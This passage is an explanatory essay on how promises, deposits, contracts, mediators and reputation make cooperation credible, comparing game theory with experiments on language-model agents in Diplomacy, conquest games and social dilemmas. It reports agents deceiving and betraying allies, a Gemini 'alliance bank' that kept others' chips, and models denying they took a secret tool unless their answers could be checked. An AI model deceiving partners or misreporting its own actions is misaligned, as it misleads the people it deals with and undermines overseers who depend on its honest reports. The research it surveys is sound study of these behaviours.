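The experiments gave agents different reasons to keep their word:

| Experiment | Who wrote the message | Does a player gain by breaking a cooperative promise? | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, assigned announcements | The researchers | In some games | One round |
| *When Agents Lie* | The agents | In some games | Ten rounds |
| *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* | The agents | In two games of four | Ten rounds |
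| Chupilkin | The agents | Yes | Up to ten periods |
| El Mir and colleagues | The agents, apart from the scripted liar | No, if the others cooperate | Five rounds |
| Zeng and Rudzicz | The agents | Yes, at first | About 30 games with the channel |

Payoffs explain much of the agents' behavior. When hunting the stag was the best choice for anyone who believed the messages, agents nearly always hunted it at first, and several models gave nothing to the common pool when giving cost them tokens. Both results roughly match what the tests for self-committing messages predict. But small models cooperated more after talking even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which payoffs can't explain.

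Playing repeatedly gives agents a reason to protect a useful relationship, as the card players' pact suggests. It isn't enough by itself, since agents in *When Agents Lie* broke nearly all their announcements in some ten-round games. It may also matter whether agents know when the game will end. When Chupilkin told agents there would be exactly ten periods, all 80 games ended in war, 60 of them in the first period. But Ostrom's groups of people who could talk face to face kept cooperating even in the last round. The comparison is imperfect because Chupilkin's agents couldn't send messages in the games with a known end.

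Small changes to a prompt can have effects as large as a change in the rules. El Mir and colleagues hid some of the players' messages from each agent. All four agents hunted the stag in at most 5% of rounds when the prompt disclosed this, and in 80–100% when it didn't. The researchers think the disclosure led agents to treat players they couldn't hear as a risk. However, that prompt also asked, "Is it safe to cooperate?", which may have suggested that risk. Instructions about character matter too, as the Gemma agents with honest and deceptive personas showed.

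The effect of writing one's own promise is harder to isolate, because the experiments with assigned and self-written announcements also differed in their models, number of rounds and planning stage. A fair test would give the same models the same games and change only who writes the announcement. Until someone runs that test, the 56.6% is best read as a measure of how little an assigned announcement constrains a model's actions.

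Results for newer and larger models are also mixed. GPT-5 started a war in nearly every game against a copy of itself, while Claude Sonnet never did so unless the researchers added a third player or revealed when the game would end. Qwen3-30B kept its assigned announcements more often than any other model, yet the model of that name was the least reliable payer in Wyse and colleagues' game. Qwen3-30B may have kept its announcements because it failed to notice better options. In 81% of scenarios in the three-player joint project, it passed up a gain that would have hurt nobody.

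Zeng and Rudzicz also tested a related kind of honesty in more recent models. They offered each model a secret tool and later asked those that accepted it whether they had. When the questioner could see only the model's answer, Claude Sonnet 5 always denied it, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes did, and Claude Opus 5 never did. Nearly all the denials disappeared when the questioner could check the record. So if Blue wants to know whether Red has kept its promises to other players, it should check the game's log instead of asking Red.

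## What makes a commitment binding or costly to break

If Blue doubts Red's word, it can ask Red to give up the means to attack, leave a deposit, sign a contract or let someone else make its moves. The main advantage of these devices is that Blue doesn't have to judge Red's character. But they all require something Blue may lack, such as a trustworthy third party or a clear view of what Red has done.

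### Giving up the option

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that a player can gain by irreversibly giving up some freedom to choose. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would cost him over $21,000, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

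According to Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, Schelling's idea offered a solution to a central problem of American foreign policy after 1945, which was how to threaten war credibly to defend distant interests. One of Schelling's own examples is stationing a small force where it cannot escape, which makes full resistance more likely if an enemy attacks.

To make a promise of peace binding, Red has to give up its ability to attack. Schelling suggests that two countries that agree not to use an island for military purposes may have to make the island useless. Red could similarly march its border army three turns away. Nobody has to enforce this commitment, because the army is too far away to attack quickly, but Red also loses the ability to defend the border if Blue attacks.

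Such a commitment is wasted if Blue can't see it or if Red can secretly undo it. It can also backfire when both sides commit at once. Schelling imagines a society where the words "cross my heart" are absolutely binding and people bargain by letter. If the buyer mails a final offer of $16,000 while the seller mails a final demand for $19,000, neither can back down and there is no sale.

Both players must be bound if they choose at the same time, but Schelling points out that if one moves first, only the other has to be bound. Suppose Blue moves first, and Red has bound itself to answer peace with peace and an attack with an attack. Blue then gets 2 from peace and 1 from attacking, so it keeps the peace.

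### Deposits and hostages

A deposit leaves Red free to attack but makes attacking expensive. Suppose Red and Blue each leave a deposit of 1.5 with a referee, who returns it only to a player that keeps the peace. Losing the deposit works like a fine, so any deposit above 1 makes peace the better choice.

The referee is the weak point because the other side can bargain with them. In Schelling's example, the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the buyer's bet and threaten otherwise to sell for $16,000, in which case the third party would collect nothing. The buyer could guard against this by betting with so many people that the seller couldn't negotiate with them all. A referee who keeps a forfeited deposit also gains by finding a breach, and if the deposit goes to Blue, Blue gains by alleging one.

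A deposit can also become too small. If Red's gain from attacking rises from 1 to 4 as the game nears its end, a deposit of 1.5 no longer protects Blue.

Hostages work without an outside enforcer because each side holds something the other values. The hostage Red gives Blue must be worth more to Red than the gain from attacking, but ideally worth little to Blue, who might otherwise keep it whatever Red does. Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will inform on him. The prisoner can confess a ruinous secret, which the kidnapper can reveal if the prisoner talks. A prisoner without one might have to commit a shameful act in front of the kidnapper.

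### Contracts with payments between players

Instead of depositing anything in advance, Red and Blue can agree that a player who attacks alone will pay its victim. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, define a contract as a set of payments between players that depend on their actions and add up to zero. It creates no new value and leaves every action available. With a payment of 1.5 from a lone defector to its victim, the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes:

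| | Blue cooperates | Blue defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Red cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Red defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Red now does better by cooperating whatever Blue does. More generally, suppose the payment is *t*. If Blue cooperates, Red gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − *t* by defecting. If Blue defects, Red gets *t* by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is better for Red in both cases if *t* is greater than 1.

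The victim has to receive the money. If a lone defector paid a referee instead, a Red that cooperated against an attacking Blue would still get 0, so it would do better to attack and get 1. Paying the victim removes Red's fear of being exploited as well as its temptation to exploit Blue.

Both players also have to accept the contract. Tewolde and colleagues cite a proof that players who can only commit to payments separately will not reach cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Someone then has to collect the payment, which is difficult if the defector has spent its money or if the victim's loss has no price, as when Blue has been eliminated and can't use compensation.

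### Mediators

A mediator is a third party that chooses actions for the players who delegate to it, similar to how navigation apps plan routes for many drivers at once. In the version Tewolde and colleagues study, players know the mediator's full plan before they decide whether to delegate.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a mediator can support cooperation with a simple plan. If both players delegate their moves, the mediator cooperates for both. If only one delegates, it defects for that player. When Blue delegates, Red gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by staying out. When Blue stays out, Red gets the same payoff from delegating as from defecting. Red therefore never does worse by delegating, although it gives up control of its move.

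This protection depends on the mediator's plan. If the mediator cooperated for anyone who delegated, a player who delegated alone would get 0 against an attacker. The players also have to trust the mediator to follow its published plan, and they gain nothing if neither delegates. Both players attacking without delegating is still an equilibrium.

### Costs paid now and costs paid on backing down

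Red can also try to convince Blue by accepting a loss or the risk of one. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways for national leaders to do this. A leader sinks costs by spending money at once, such as on mobilising troops. A leader ties hands by taking a step that will hurt them only if they fail to follow through, such as making a public pledge that voters would be angry to see broken.

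To see the difference, suppose Blue faces one of two kinds of Red. One has the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, and the other has the arms-race payoffs, under which Red prefers peace if it expects peace. Blue attacks any Red it doesn't trust, so either kind gets a payoff of 1 without Blue's trust. The table shows how much each gains by winning that trust in different ways.

| How Red wins Blue's trust | Prisoner's Dilemma Red | Arms-race Red |
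|---|---|---|
| A free message | Gains 2, then attacks | Gains 2, keeps the peace |
| A fee of 1.5, never returned | Gains 0.5, then attacks | Gains 0.5, keeps the peace |
| A deposit of 1.5, lost if it attacks | Gains 1, keeps the peace | Gains 2, keeps the peace |

Blue learns nothing from the fee in this example, because both kinds of Red have the same reason to pay it. A fee above 2 would deter both. A sunk cost works as a costly signal only if it hurts attackers more than the other kind of Red, or if attackers gain less from being trusted. It also can't change what Red does next, since Red has lost the money either way.

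Both kinds of Red are also willing to leave the deposit, so Blue doesn't learn which kind it faces. But Blue no longer needs to know, because both will keep the peace. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, describes Fearon's distinction in the same way, treating tying hands as commitment and sinking costs as signalling.

Fearon's model concerns threats in a crisis. In its equilibria, leaders never bluff, whether they signal by tying their hands or by sinking costs, and they do better on average by tying their hands. But tying hands also creates a greater risk of war, since a leader who has made retreat very damaging may have to fight. Fearon acknowledges as a puzzle that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model doesn't seem to work in every real case.

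*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two more kinds of cost. Instalment costs are fixed costs that fall due later, such as the upkeep of a foreign military base. The sender pays reducible costs at once but can recover them by keeping its word, as with a refundable deposit. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds made a signal more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did when it was low. This suggests that a small refundable deposit may reassure people more than a small gift, though the experiments measured what people believed, not whether senders kept their word.

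### When the future does the enforcing

Players who meet repeatedly can punish a broken promise themselves. Suppose Red and Blue play the Prisoner's Dilemma over and over, and after each round there is a chance *d* of another. Each keeps the peace until the other attacks and then attacks forever. Red can expect the following totals:

Keeping the peace: 2 + 2*d* + 2*d*² + … = 2/(1 − *d*)

Attacking now: 3 + *d* + *d*² + … = 3 + *d*/(1 − *d*)

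Keeping the peace is at least as good for Red as attacking if *d* is one half or more. Red gains 1 immediately by attacking but loses 1 in every later round. At *d* = ½ there is one later round on average, so the gain and the expected loss are equal.

This arrangement can make Red's promise credible, but it isn't binding, because Red can attack in any round and no outsider will punish Red for it. The next table shows expected totals when *d* is 0.8 and each player chooses one plan for the whole game.

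| | Blue keeps the peace until Red attacks | Blue always attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Red keeps the peace until Blue attacks** | 10, 10 | 4, 7 |
| **Red always attacks** | 7, 4 | 5, 5 |

Repetition turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a stag hunt. "I'll keep the peace as long as you do" is now self-committing, because if Red expects Blue to believe it and do the same, Red gets 10 by keeping its word and 7 by attacking. Red needs to be only a quarter sure that Blue will do the same to prefer keeping its word, compared with seven eighths in Aumann's example. The promise still isn't self-signalling, because a Red that always attacks also benefits from being trusted, getting 7 if Blue trusts it and 5 if Blue doesn't.

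A known last round removes the incentive to keep the peace. If Red and Blue know they will play exactly ten rounds, neither has anything to lose by attacking in the tenth. Since both will attack in the tenth round whatever happens before it, keeping the peace in the ninth earns no reward, so they attack then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Chupilkin's agents all went to war when they knew the game would last ten periods, as this argument predicts, although many people do not behave this way.

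A conquest game may have no announced last round, but players can often see the end approaching. Blue can also lose the ability to retaliate before the game ends. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Blue can punish Red just as well after an attack as before it, but on a map a successful attack may leave Blue with no army. The threat of retaliation then no longer gives Red a reason to keep its promise, even if many turns remain.

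Schelling suggests building trust through small exchanges. If two people each promise to give $1 million to the Red Cross provided the other does too, whoever gives first risks the whole sum. If they split the money into many small gifts and take turns, each risks only one small gift at a time. Red and Blue could likewise withdraw their border troops a few at a time. A player could still cheat on the last step, but would gain little if that step is small enough.

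### Reputation

Reputation extends this punishment to players who have never met. Red keeps its promise to Blue because other players might hear of a betrayal and refuse to deal with Red.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, analysed a game in which players repeatedly meet new partners and can give up an amount *c* to give their partner a larger benefit *b*. If everyone can see every past action, players can sustain cooperation provided they value a payoff in the next round at least *c*/*b* as much as the same payoff now. In the Prisoner's Dilemma table, a player who cooperates loses 1 and the other gains 2, so this threshold is again one half.

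If only the two partners see what happened, the only equilibrium is for everyone to defect. Similarly, Schelling argues that staking their reputation on not giving way commits negotiators only if outsiders learn both what they demanded and what they accepted. A private alliance offer has the same weakness, because if Red denies having made Blue an offer, Green may not know whether to believe Blue.

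Gossip can replace a public record, but it is usually also cheap talk. Zhu and colleagues prove that cooperation can survive if victims report honestly, but that universal defection is also an equilibrium. In their experiments, language model agents that could post public comments about their partners cooperated more than agents that couldn't, and the group gradually shut out persistent defectors. The agents could compare the gossip with their own experience, which helped them discount false reports.

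### Enforced and broken agreements in Diplomacy

Earlier evidence from the game Diplomacy covers both agents that can break their agreements and agents that can't. *Agent Madoff* (2019) describes a negotiating program of the same name from a competition in which the software made every deal binding. Entrants wrote only the part that negotiated, and all used one shared program to choose the moves not fixed by a deal. They had to work out which deals to make, but not whether a partner would honour them.

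Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how much binding agreements helped agents that could negotiate when they played against otherwise identical agents that couldn't. With peace contracts, which banned attacks between the two sides, the negotiators won up to 1.56 times as often. With contracts that fixed each side's exact moves for the next turn, they won up to 2.49 times as often. Fixing the exact moves lets two agents coordinate them, which a peace contract doesn't do.

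Once some agents could break their agreements, honest agents became easy to exploit. Even an agent that chose its moves as if it had no contracts won significantly more often than agents that kept theirs.

The researchers then gave the honest agents two ways to respond. Some stopped negotiating with any agent that had broken a contract, which greatly reduced the advantage of breaking agreements and sometimes reversed it. Others began to value lowering the offender's chance of winning as much as raising their own. When most agents punished offenders this way, an agent that broke contracts whenever it saw a gain won much less often than the punishing agents.

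An agent that waited longer to betray its partners did slightly better. Kramár and colleagues designed it to keep its agreements until the immediate gain from a breach was large enough and the other players were too weak to retaliate effectively. They tuned both thresholds for play against six punishing agents. The resulting agent honoured 99.7–99.8% of its contracts and won 1.0–1.7% more often than its opponents. In games where it broke an agreement under peace contracts, the breach came on average on turn 82 and the game lasted 101 turns. It won 53% of those games, but it had chosen to break agreements when it was already in a strong position.

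Punishment therefore produced almost complete honesty, with a follow-through rate of 99.8%, but it did not make the promises binding. They gave little protection when betrayal was most advantageous.

Punishing others also hurts the punisher, particularly when many agents break agreements, so each agent has some reason to leave it to others. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of punishing agents was close to an equilibrium but not fully stable. People in Ostrom's experiments had a similar problem when the fees and fines used up what they gained from cooperating.

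### Comparing the devices with language models

Tewolde and colleagues tested repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts with the same language models. They used four social dilemmas:

- The Prisoner's Dilemma has the payoffs used here.
- In a public goods game, three players each decide whether to contribute to a pool that grows by half and is then shared equally.
- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5, and the one with the lower price gains at the other's expense.
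- In a trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The researchers prompted each model to maximise its own points. They tested every combination of models three times, producing more than 50,000 decisions in total.

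In the unmodified games, five of the models nearly always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time, but only about a fifth of the time in the public goods game.

For repetition, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and the models could see the last three rounds. For reputation, partners changed every round, and models saw either just their partner's recent record or that record plus those of the partner's earlier partners. For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a plan, the models voted, and they then decided whether to use the winning plan.

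The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, calculated from the published average payoffs. A score of 0 corresponds to the payoff when everyone defects, and 1 to the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified game | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
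| Repetition, same partners | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, partner's record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, longer chain of records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Contracts and mediation were the most effective overall, and contracts had their largest advantage in the public goods game. Repetition worked nearly as well as mediation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and worked best in the trust game. Repetition's average fell by about half when partners changed, even though players could still see how their new partners had behaved.

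Theory doesn't predict these differences. Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four devices can support full cooperation in equilibrium, provided that another round is likely enough and, for reputation, that players can see the longer chain of records. But universal defection is also an equilibrium under every device, so the models may still fail to reach the cooperative one. A contract makes cooperation easier to reach, because once both sides have accepted a good contract, cooperating is each side's best choice whatever the other does. With repetition, cooperating is the best choice only if the partner will reward it.

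The models handled reputation particularly badly. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners with no record. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they earned less as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 90%, although a good reputation should be more valuable when more rounds are likely. Blue therefore shouldn't assume that Red will protect its reputation just because doing so would benefit Red.

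Competition between the models helped. The researchers simulated populations in which models that earned more became more common. These populations achieved at least 99% of the possible gain on average under repetition, mediation and contracts, compared with 2% without any of these devices.

*CoopEval* didn't test cheap talk. Its appendix excludes it on theoretical grounds, because defection remains the better action in a social dilemma even after players talk. This is correct if players care only about points and always choose the best action. But people often cooperate more after talking, and so did the small models in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, even in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The appendix therefore doesn't show what the six models in *CoopEval* would have done if they could have exchanged promises. A direct comparison would require adding a message channel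 to the same games.

### Gaps, enforcers and threats

Even a perfectly enforced contract covers only what its terms mention. Kramár and colleagues' peace contracts lasted for one turn, so an agent could honour one while moving its army into position to attack on the next turn. Longer contracts have gaps too, because nobody can list every way to harm a neighbour. For example, Red might keep every term of a pact with Blue while giving Green the information it needs to invade Blue.

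Some promises are also hard to put in a contract because nobody can observe whether the promiser kept them. Schelling gives the example of someone who sells a vote in a secret election. The buyer can't see the ballot, so he may have to base payment on whether his candidate wins, which depends on many other people. A pact in which Red promises to "do its best" against Green has the same problem, because Blue can count the troops Red sends but can't observe how hard Red tries.

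Enforcement also moves the problem of trust to the enforcer. Schelling imagines firms that specialise in holding other people's commitments and succeed only because of their reputation for never renegotiating. Their clients' promises would be binding, but the firms would be honest only because their future business depended on it. Game software is harder to corrupt, but players still have to trust whoever writes and runs it.

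A contract can also bind a player to a bad deal. In *CoopEval*'s public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 points each player gets when everyone cooperates. These averages are uncertain because results varied widely between runs, but Tewolde and colleagues also observed that Claude could be "overly nice" under contracts. Total earnings in the game were high, so a measure of overall cooperation would not have shown Claude's loss.

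Anyone who can make binding promises can also make binding threats. If Red can commit to ruining both countries unless Blue hands over a province, Blue may have to give in. Schelling observes that being unable to make an enforceable promise can protect people from this kind of extortion. For example, a secret ballot stops voters from proving how they voted, so they can't sell their votes and nobody can effectively threaten them into voting a certain way.

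Players can use the same devices to cooperate against someone else. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their methods could help agents collude, and Schelling's examples include firms that want to fix prices but can't because the law won't enforce their agreement. When only one player can win the map, Green may be much worse off if Red and Blue can make an unbreakable pact than if they can't fully trust each other.

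## What counts as cooperation when nothing can be transferred or enforced

Suppose Red and Blue can't sign contracts, leave deposits or give each other troops. They can only talk and move, so an observer can judge whether they are cooperating only by their messages, their attacks and the attacks they don't make.

Red and Blue may be at peace only because peace currently suits them both. That is still cooperation, but it is a poor guide to what Red will do when attacking becomes more advantageous. To predict that, the observer needs to see Red give something up.

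### Ordering the signs by cost

The table lists five candidate signs, roughly from the least demanding to the most.

| Sign | What it costs Red | What an observer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Red offers an alliance | Nothing, unless Red dislikes lying | Red wants Blue to think it friendly |
| Red and Blue agree on terms | Still nothing | What to compare with Red's later moves |
| Red doesn't attack, although it could and would gain | The gain it gives up | Red wouldn't break the peace for that gain at that time |
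| Red helps Blue in a way that weakens Red | Whatever it gives away or leaves undefended | Red cares about Blue's survival or expects a return |
| Red and Blue achieve something neither could achieve alone | The risk that Blue doesn't do its part | They coordinated at least once |

The joint gain comes last because it is the clearest evidence that two players acted together, although Red may give up less for it than for restraint. If a fort takes two armies to capture, both players profit from capturing it, and Red loses only if Blue doesn't turn up.

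By keeping the peace, Red gives up whatever it could expect to gain by attacking. In the invented winning chances used earlier, Red gains nothing by attacking a trusting Blue while Green is strong. Attacking would raise Red's chance of winning by 15 percentage points once Green is weak, and by 20 after Green is eliminated. Peace is therefore poor evidence of Red's character early in the game and much better evidence later.

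Even when Red gives up points by holding back, its restraint only sets a lower limit on the gain that would lead it to betray its ally. A Red that passes up 15 points may be waiting for 20, much as Kramár and colleagues' most patient Diplomacy agent waited for a large enough gain.

Without transfers, Red can't give Blue anything, but it can still make moves that help Blue. In Diplomacy, for example, a unit can use its turn to support another player's unit. Red keeps the unit, so this is a coordinated move rather than a transfer. Apart from what the players say, an observer can judge cooperation only by their restraint and coordinated moves.

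Promises can be good evidence that the sender will cooperate, as those of some students and some honest agents were. Researchers learned that these promises predicted cooperative acts by checking what the senders did next. An offer can help Blue predict cooperation without being a cooperative act itself, so an observer who counts offers as cooperation will give the highest score to whoever makes the most offers, even if they don't follow through.

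Language models seem to keep promises most often when doing so requires the least sacrifice. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) tracked the promises that four models made while playing France and used GPT-4o to compare each promise with the next set of orders.

| What the model promised | Share broken, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| To stay neutral | 10–30% |
| To keep a defensive pact, such as non-aggression | 19–49% |
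| To join an attack | 60–78% |
| To support another player's unit | 66–76% |

A kept promise of support is better evidence of cooperation than a kept promise of neutrality, because it rarely happens by accident. A model with no record of its promises would still keep most promises of neutrality, simply because its orders were directed elsewhere, but it would break nearly every promise of support. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models promised what they could easily keep and broke the promises that most limited their freedom. That may be right, but the models also had difficulty writing support orders, and the game often rejected them, so some of the broken promises may have been failed attempts to keep them.

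### Whether attacking was a live option

Restraint counts as cooperation only if Red could have attacked and stood to gain from it, so a non-aggression pact between players who share no border doesn't count. Suppose Red makes ten such pacts, six with players it can't reach and four with neighbours, and breaks three of the four. Red has kept 70% of its pacts overall, but only 25% of those it could have broken. Duffy and colleagues found that models betrayed their immediate neighbours more often than other players. A pact with a distant player, Blue, starts to count once Red's troops could reach Blue. Until then, only its other terms count, such as a promise not to tell Green where Blue's armies are.

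A player may also be too busy elsewhere to attack. If Red needs every army against Green, attacking Blue would lose it more to Green than it could win from Blue, so Red gives up nothing by leaving Blue alone. Red's behaviour is more revealing on the turn when Green's pressure ends, because Red then has spare armies and perhaps a weak neighbour. A busy Red may also have stripped its border with Blue to fight Green. That exposes Red to attack, so it is good evidence that Red trusts Blue, but not that Blue can trust Red.

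Cooperation is harder to judge when two players never speak but leave their border open. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gathers recollections from people who worked with surprising AI systems. In one, the expert Diplomacy player Markus Zijlstra describes Diplodocus, a system Meta built for a version of the game without messages. When it played Germany, Diplodocus built fleets early and left its western border weak. France could have attacked, but most French players didn't, because they didn't see a Germany with fleets as a threat.

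The French players could have attacked, so their restraint passes part of the test. But they may have had better targets, and both sides can leave a border open out of indifference. An open border looks more like cooperation if each player's restraint depends on the other's, so that France would arm if Germany did.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) tested this kind of conditional restraint in a repeated bidding game where agents could both save money by bidding low. The agents were prompted to signal cooperation with a low bid, match a low bid from the opponent and punish exploitation with a high one. Over ten-round runs, they lowered their bids together until they settled on the best joint outcome. Because the prompt supplied the strategy, the experiment shows that agents can cooperate through their moves alone, but not that they would think of doing so on their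 own.

Silent signals can also deceive. Zijlstra recalls a game in which he played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Diplodocus entered one of his home provinces, which players usually take as an act of war, but then built two fleets and repeatedly ordered its units to support his. The support had no tactical use, so he read it as an offer to work together. When he began to cooperate and left himself slightly open, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack. A player gives up little by ordering support that protects nobody if the supporting unit has nothing better to do that turn.

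A joint attack on Green is good evidence that Red and Blue coordinated if they needed each other. If Green is collapsing, both may attack it in the same turn without any agreement. The evidence is stronger if one of them makes a move that would be foolish without the other, such as using its own army to help the other take a province.

Even then, the attack is evidence only that Red and Blue share a target. If it succeeds, the alliance may be closer to ending, since Red has more to gain from turning on Blue once Green is weak. O'Neill and colleagues describe a game in which an agent allied itself with two opponents, persuaded one to attack the other, and later won by betraying the attacker.

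### A conquest game with gifts but no enforcement

O'Neill and colleagues' game, Cooperate to Compete, shows these signs in practice. Four players fight over twelve territories. Each has a secret objective to control two regions at opposite corners of the map, and sees only the territories it holds or borders. On each turn, a player can open one private conversation of up to eight messages. A player who breaks a deal faces no consequence except how the others react.

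The game's one kind of transfer, called support, lets a player place up to two troops per turn on an opponent's territory. This is generous help, since a player without bonuses receives two troops per turn for itself.

Sending support to another player is a smaller sacrifice than it seems. Players receive two support tokens every turn, can't spend them on their own territory and lose any they don't use. Red can therefore send Blue two troops without removing any from its own border. The gift does strengthen a rival in a game that only one player can win. But if Blue will use the troops against Green, Red may be glad to send them even if it plans to attack Blue later.

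Forty people played 82 games, each against three AI agents. The researchers then replayed the same 82 starting positions using only agents drawn from six models. They tested Gemini 3.1 Pro separately because it was among the strongest.

| | Humans | Six models pooled | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 73.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
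| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises of support given, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Promises of support received, per deal | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

(O'Neill and colleagues give the human rate of closing deals as 73.5% in two places and 83.5% in another. It is well below the agents' rate either way.)

Humans and agents differed most clearly in how much support they promised compared with how much they were promised. Humans promised support in about one deal in sixteen but were promised it in roughly one in three. The agents promised more support than they were promised. If we measured cooperation by help offered, the agents would look far more cooperative than the humans, although the tokens they offered would otherwise have expired.

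The evidence on reliability is weaker than the abstract suggests. In it, O'Neill and colleagues write that humans are "significantly less reliable partners" than agents based on language models. The gap between humans and the pooled agents is about five percentage points, and a gap at least that large would arise 43% of the time if there were no real difference. Only the comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro is statistically significant.

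The follow-through rate also combines promises that are much harder to keep with ones that are easier. It covers non-aggression pacts, promised troops and joint attacks, and software checks each against the player's later actions. A pact with a player who is out of reach, like Red's six distant pacts, would presumably count as kept. A fairer comparison would include only agreements that the player could have gained from breaking.

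### Deceptive agents that mostly keep their deals

The researchers next changed the instructions or options of one agent at a time and ran 162 games for each change.

| Change to the agent | Games won | Negotiations with deception | Agreements kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 21.1% | 70.6% |
| No negotiation | 12.3% | – | – |
| Keep to one partner | 16.7% | 7.4% | 77.0% |
| Bargain harder | 30.9% | 30.3% | 63.9% |
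| Seek more support | 30.9% | 22.9% | 69.6% |
| Deceive when necessary | 32.7% | 83.0% | 62.2% |

Losing the ability to negotiate nearly halved an agent's win rate, which is good evidence that negotiating helps the player who can do it, even though nothing enforces the deals. The result doesn't show that negotiating helps the group, because the agent's three opponents could still negotiate with one another, and when one player wins, the others lose.

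The agent that kept to one partner looks the most cooperative in the table because it deceived least and kept the most agreements. It won less often than the unchanged agent, though that difference could be chance. The agent instructed to deceive won most often, so a high win rate in this game doesn't show that an agent is a good partner.

The last row also shows that the follow-through rate is a poor measure of good faith. Deceptive negotiations roughly quadrupled, from 21.1% to 83.0%, but the share of agreements kept fell by only about eight points. This is partly because the prompt told the agent to use deception to convince others that actions that benefited it also benefited them. An agent can do that and still carry out every term. For example, Red can truthfully promise to attack Green's left fort while hiding that the attack will open Red's way into Blue's territory.

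The deception figures depend on the judgement of another AI model, GPT-5.2. It read the messages and the private reasoning of the agent that opened the conversation, then decided whether that agent had lied, misled or hidden its intentions in bad faith. The change is large enough that errors in this judgement are unlikely to explain it. But Blue can't see Red's private reasoning, and from the outside an agent that keeps 62% of its agreements looks much like one that keeps 71%.

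### Gifts that don't show goodwill

If an agent gives up too little by offering a support token, a gift of something the giver could have used should be better evidence of cooperation, though it can still mislead. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a town in which agents work in factories, send messages, give each other cash and attack one another. Each agent starts with seven to nine units of cash and needs about one per day to survive.

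In one run, the agents were prompted to reject benevolence and focus on their own advantage. Agent 9 gave agent 12 one unit of cash, with a note about strengthening their alliance. Agent 12 later counted agent 9 among its key allies, decided to avoid attacks, and thanked agent 9 for the alliance. Agent 9 thanked agent 12 and suggested discussing a factory merger to secure their future. It attacked agent 12 the same day, with the message "Sorry, it's just business."

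The gift was worth a day's survival, and it slightly weakened agent 9, since agents with more cash are more likely to win their attacks. But a giver who then attacks the recipient and wins takes all of the recipient's cash, including whatever is left of the gift. If the recipient hasn't spent the gift and the attack has an even chance of success, giving one unit costs the attacker half a unit on average. The gift therefore cost an insincere giver less than a sincere one, the reverse of a costly signal.

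In another run, the researchers prompted agents to value benevolence. Agent 6 gave agent 19 one unit of cash, also with a note about strengthening their bond. Agent 19 gave back half a unit, and the two kept exchanging resources. Agent 6's first gift was the same size as agent 9's and had a similar note, so a recipient could not have told the two givers apart by their gifts. The two cases show that an observer has to compare the size of a gift with what the giver could gain by attacking, but the researchers chose them as illustrations, so they don't show how often gifts precede attacks.

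Who receives the goods also matters. So Long Sucker is a four-player game that John Nash and three other game theorists designed in 1950, and winning it requires betraying an ally. When AI models played it against each other, Google's Gemini offered to hold other players' chips in what it called an "alliance bank". It promised to return the chips, then later announced that the bank had closed.

Gemini asked the other players to hand over their chips but left no deposit to back its own promise. The transfer was therefore evidence that the others trusted Gemini, but not that Gemini deserved their trust. There was also no neutral referee, because Gemini was competing against the players whose chips it held.

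Counting offers would have been just as misleading. According to *Deception Scales*, which covers 146 games between AI players, GPT-OSS made 156 alliance proposals and Gemini made 23. In the longest games with talk, Gemini won 90% and GPT-OSS won 10%. Gemini also won 70% of the longest games without talk, so most of its success can't have come from the bank or any other message. The published rates for these games are all multiples of 10%, which suggests that very few were played.

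The same tactics seem to have worked much less well on people. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* reports that 605 people later played against the AI opponents and won 88.4% of the games. People may have seen through the false promises, or they may just have been better at the game.

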